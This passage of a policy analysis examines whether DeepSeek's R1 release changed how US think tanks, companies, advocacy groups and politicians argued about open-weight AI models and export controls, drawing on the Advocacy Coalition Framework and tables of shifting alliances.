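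### Six organisations before and after R1

The comparison below is only illustrative, because it covers just six organisations whose views are on record for both years. The 2024 entries for Meta, IBM and Stanford come from *Compelling responses to NTIA’s AI Open Model Weights RFC*, for which the Open Source Initiative, a group that campaigns for open source, selected the comments. Several of the 2025 entries come from quotations that Just Security collected.

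| Organisation | 2024 | 2025 | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for a New American Security (CNAS) | Open weights do not particularly help American security, and they get round chip controls | America should stay at the frontier of open models and release uncensored versions of Chinese ones | Position |
| OpenAI | America needs open and closed models, and developers should test the most capable for catastrophic risks | America needs both in order to compete with China | Main argument |
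| Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI | With Princeton researchers: judge open models by the risk they add compared with closed ones | Open innovation is a strategic advantage for the United States | Main argument |
| Meta | American open models serve the national interest | American open models are essential for beating China | Emphasis |
| IBM | Open innovation improves safety and national competitiveness | Restricting open models too much would slow America in the race | Emphasis |
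| Center for Data Innovation | Restrictions would fail to reduce risk and would hurt American competitiveness | Restrictions would help DeepSeek win developers in Africa | Example |

Meta, IBM and the Center for Data Innovation barely changed their positions. They had linked openness with the national interest or competitiveness ten months before R1, and DeepSeek gave them a better example. This supports the explanation that the arguments were already circulating.

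OpenAI kept its position but changed its argument for it. In its comment, OpenAI (2024) described working with Microsoft to stop hackers linked to foreign governments from using its models, which it could not have done if the hackers had run the models on their own machines. A year later, Lehane wrote that DeepSeek showed America's lead was "not wide and is narrowing", and that any controls on weights should help American models spread further than Chinese ones. Stanford HAI (2025) likewise put open innovation first among its recommendations and described it as good for American competitiveness.

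The wording of the consultations could explain both changes. In 2024 the government asked about the risks and benefits of open weights. In 2025 it asked how to carry out an order whose stated aim was American "global dominance". Lehane quoted that phrase at the top of OpenAI's reply. Anyone hoping to influence the plan had good reason to write about competition, even if DeepSeek had released nothing.

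The wording explains less about CNAS, since the 2024 consultation had also asked whether open weights served American national security. In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, Withers (2024) answered that foreign users could benefit from open weights as easily as Americans, and that countries with weaker models would benefit more. Withers suggested that, as long as America led, it could encourage the spread of models about as good as China's, or slightly better, while discouraging the release of its most advanced ones.

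Under that strategy, the right amount of openness depends on how good Chinese models are. Once DeepSeek had published a model close to OpenAI's o1, America could release much stronger models than before without giving China anything new. Withers had also expected open models to fall further behind closed ones because of rising costs and growing secrecy, and R1 was a strong counterexample.

In *The Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (March 2025), Chilukuri, Depp and their CNAS colleagues cited R1 as proof that China was projecting leadership in cheap open-source AI. They proposed that the United States quickly release versions of Chinese models without the censorship. They also wanted more money for enforcing chip controls, and a narrower, more technical version of the US–China working group on AI that Biden had set up. The last proposal would not obviously have pleased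 the new administration.

CNAS is the best example of R1 changing a position, but the evidence is far from conclusive. Withers wrote its 2024 comment, while Chilukuri, Depp and others wrote the 2025 one, so the difference may only reflect disagreement within the think tank.

### Organisations and politicians with fixed interests

A stronger test is to look for people who changed position while their party and business interests stayed the same. CNAS comes close to meeting this test, since it is bipartisan and sells no models.

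The Center for Democracy & Technology, another non-profit, kept opposing restrictions on open-weight models but changed its argument. In May 2024 it joined the ACLU in opposing the ENFORCE Act, for reasons that had little to do with China. By March 2025 it was warning that restrictions would "cede leadership in the open model ecosystem to foreign adversaries". R1 made that warning more plausible, but the group also had reason to make it because Trump's officials were likely to read it.

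*NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024), from the safety advocacy group Center for AI Policy, recommended keeping the weights of high-risk models from becoming widely available. Its 2025 requests quoted by Just Security were about other things, including a clear definition of frontier AI, realistic simulations of AI emergencies, and an extra $75 million a year for the agency that enforces chip controls. This fits the view that R1 made American limits on weights less useful, but it fits equally well with a small campaign group asking a new government for things it might agree to.

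John Moolenaar changed more clearly, from sponsoring the ENFORCE Act to calling for American open models. He was a Republican throughout and had no AI product to sell. But a Republican White House had endorsed open models in July 2025, so his party's position had already changed. He made the call 22 months after R1, mainly because companies were using Alibaba's and Moonshot's models, so the gradual rise of Chinese models explains his change better than R1 does.

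### The Advocacy Coalition Framework

Political scientists have long studied how shocks change policy. Paul Sabatier set out the Advocacy Coalition Framework in 1988 and developed it with Hank Jenkins-Smith in their 1993 book *Policy Change and Learning*. They described policy as a long contest between coalitions of officials, companies, researchers and campaigners who share beliefs and coordinate their work.

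They divided those beliefs into three levels. Deep core beliefs are general convictions, such as those about liberty or security. Core policy beliefs apply those convictions to a whole field, such as the belief that America must keep advanced AI from its rivals. Secondary beliefs concern the means, such as whether a particular export licence would work. People give up secondary beliefs most easily and rarely abandon deep core beliefs.

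Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith expected alliances to stay fairly stable for a decade or so. They proposed that major policy change requires both a shock from outside the field, such as an economic crisis or a new governing coalition, and somebody to take advantage of it. Sabatier and Christopher Weible later added other routes to change, including shocks within a field, learning, and negotiated agreements.

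The framework predicts much of what happened after R1. China hawks remained hostile to Beijing and still wanted to deny it an advantage, but many changed their minds about whether restricting American weights was a useful means of doing so. In work on American offshore oil policy, Jenkins-Smith and Gilbert St. Clair had also suggested that campaign groups are less free to change position than business groups. This fits the behavior of the ACLU, which kept its position, and Meta, which changed its release policy twice.

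Research on shocks in other fields also gives reasons not to credit R1 with too much. The 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident in the United States led Sweden to hold a referendum on nuclear power the next year. Daniel Nohrstedt's 2005 study found that the tactical interests of Swedish parties, which were facing an election, were an important reason. Elizabeth Albright's 2011 study of Hungarian flood policy found that a series of extreme floods led to change in combination with wider political changes, including the country's move from communism to democracy. R1 also arrived during a political change, and politicians and lobbyists used it for their own purposes.

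The framework is less useful for deciding how much R1 mattered, because a new government also counts as a shock. It would predict change after 20 January 2025 with or without DeepSeek. It also works best over periods of a decade or more, while the dispute over open weights had lasted only a few years. The framework further assumes that members of a coalition share core beliefs about policy. The hawks and safety advocates who supported the ENFORCE Act wanted different things from it, so under the framework they would be separate coalitions that had briefly cooperated.

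### The agreements one by one

The table lists the main cross-camp agreements in this case, including those that survived.

| Parties | Shared policy | Premise | Effect of R1 | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China hawks and safety advocates | Chip export controls | The controls keep China well behind | Cast doubt on the premise, though supporters blamed loopholes | Survived |
| China hawks and safety advocates | Power to control exports of model weights | Withholding American weights keeps a capability out of circulation | Contradicted the premise for models at R1's level | Broke for open models, survived in part for closed ones |
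| Civil-liberties groups and businesses | No controls on open weights | None in common | Gave both an argument about Chinese competition | Survived |
| AI companies, open-source advocates and safety advocates | A federal body that tests AI models | Officials need their own evidence of what models can do | Gave officials a capable foreign model to test | Survived under a new name |
| OpenAI and China hawks | Limits on some Chinese models | Beijing can force Chinese developers to hand over data or alter models | Prompted the agreement | Formed anew, then weakened in July 2026 |
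| Open-source advocates and China hawks | More American open models | Others will build on Chinese models if America offers no good ones | Made the premise believable in Washington | Formed anew |
| Anthropic and signatories of the July 2026 industry letter | No ban on open weights | A ban would do little to stop attackers, or would hurt customers and defenders | Little direct effect, since Kimi K3 prompted both statements | Formed anew |

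R1's influence is clearest in OpenAI's proposal to limit some Chinese models. Lehane made the proposal seven weeks after R1's release and named DeepSeek repeatedly in it.

The agreement on controlling weights had produced no controls on open models before R1 appeared, so R1 affected it less than it might seem. R1 probably made the idea of controlling weights harder to revive.

Chip controls are the clearest case where R1 damaged a premise behind an agreement but the agreement held. R1 never seriously threatened the agreement on a testing body. OpenAI had backed the AI Safety Institute in 2024, and in March 2025 Anthropic and the Center for Data Innovation, which disagreed about much else, both asked the new administration to keep it.

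The agreement to build American open models had several causes. Meta, IBM and others had argued for openness on national grounds in 2024, and Trump had ordered a plan for American AI dominance before most politicians had heard of DeepSeek. The spread of Qwen would eventually have drawn attention to Chinese models anyway. Hawks and open-source advocates would probably have reached much the same agreement without R1, perhaps six months later, though this is only a guess. That delay would have mattered for the AI Action Plan, which the White House published on 23 July 2025, at about the time downloads of Chinese models were overtaking those of American ones. Without R1, the officials writing the plan would have had much less reason to treat open models as a matter of national strategy.
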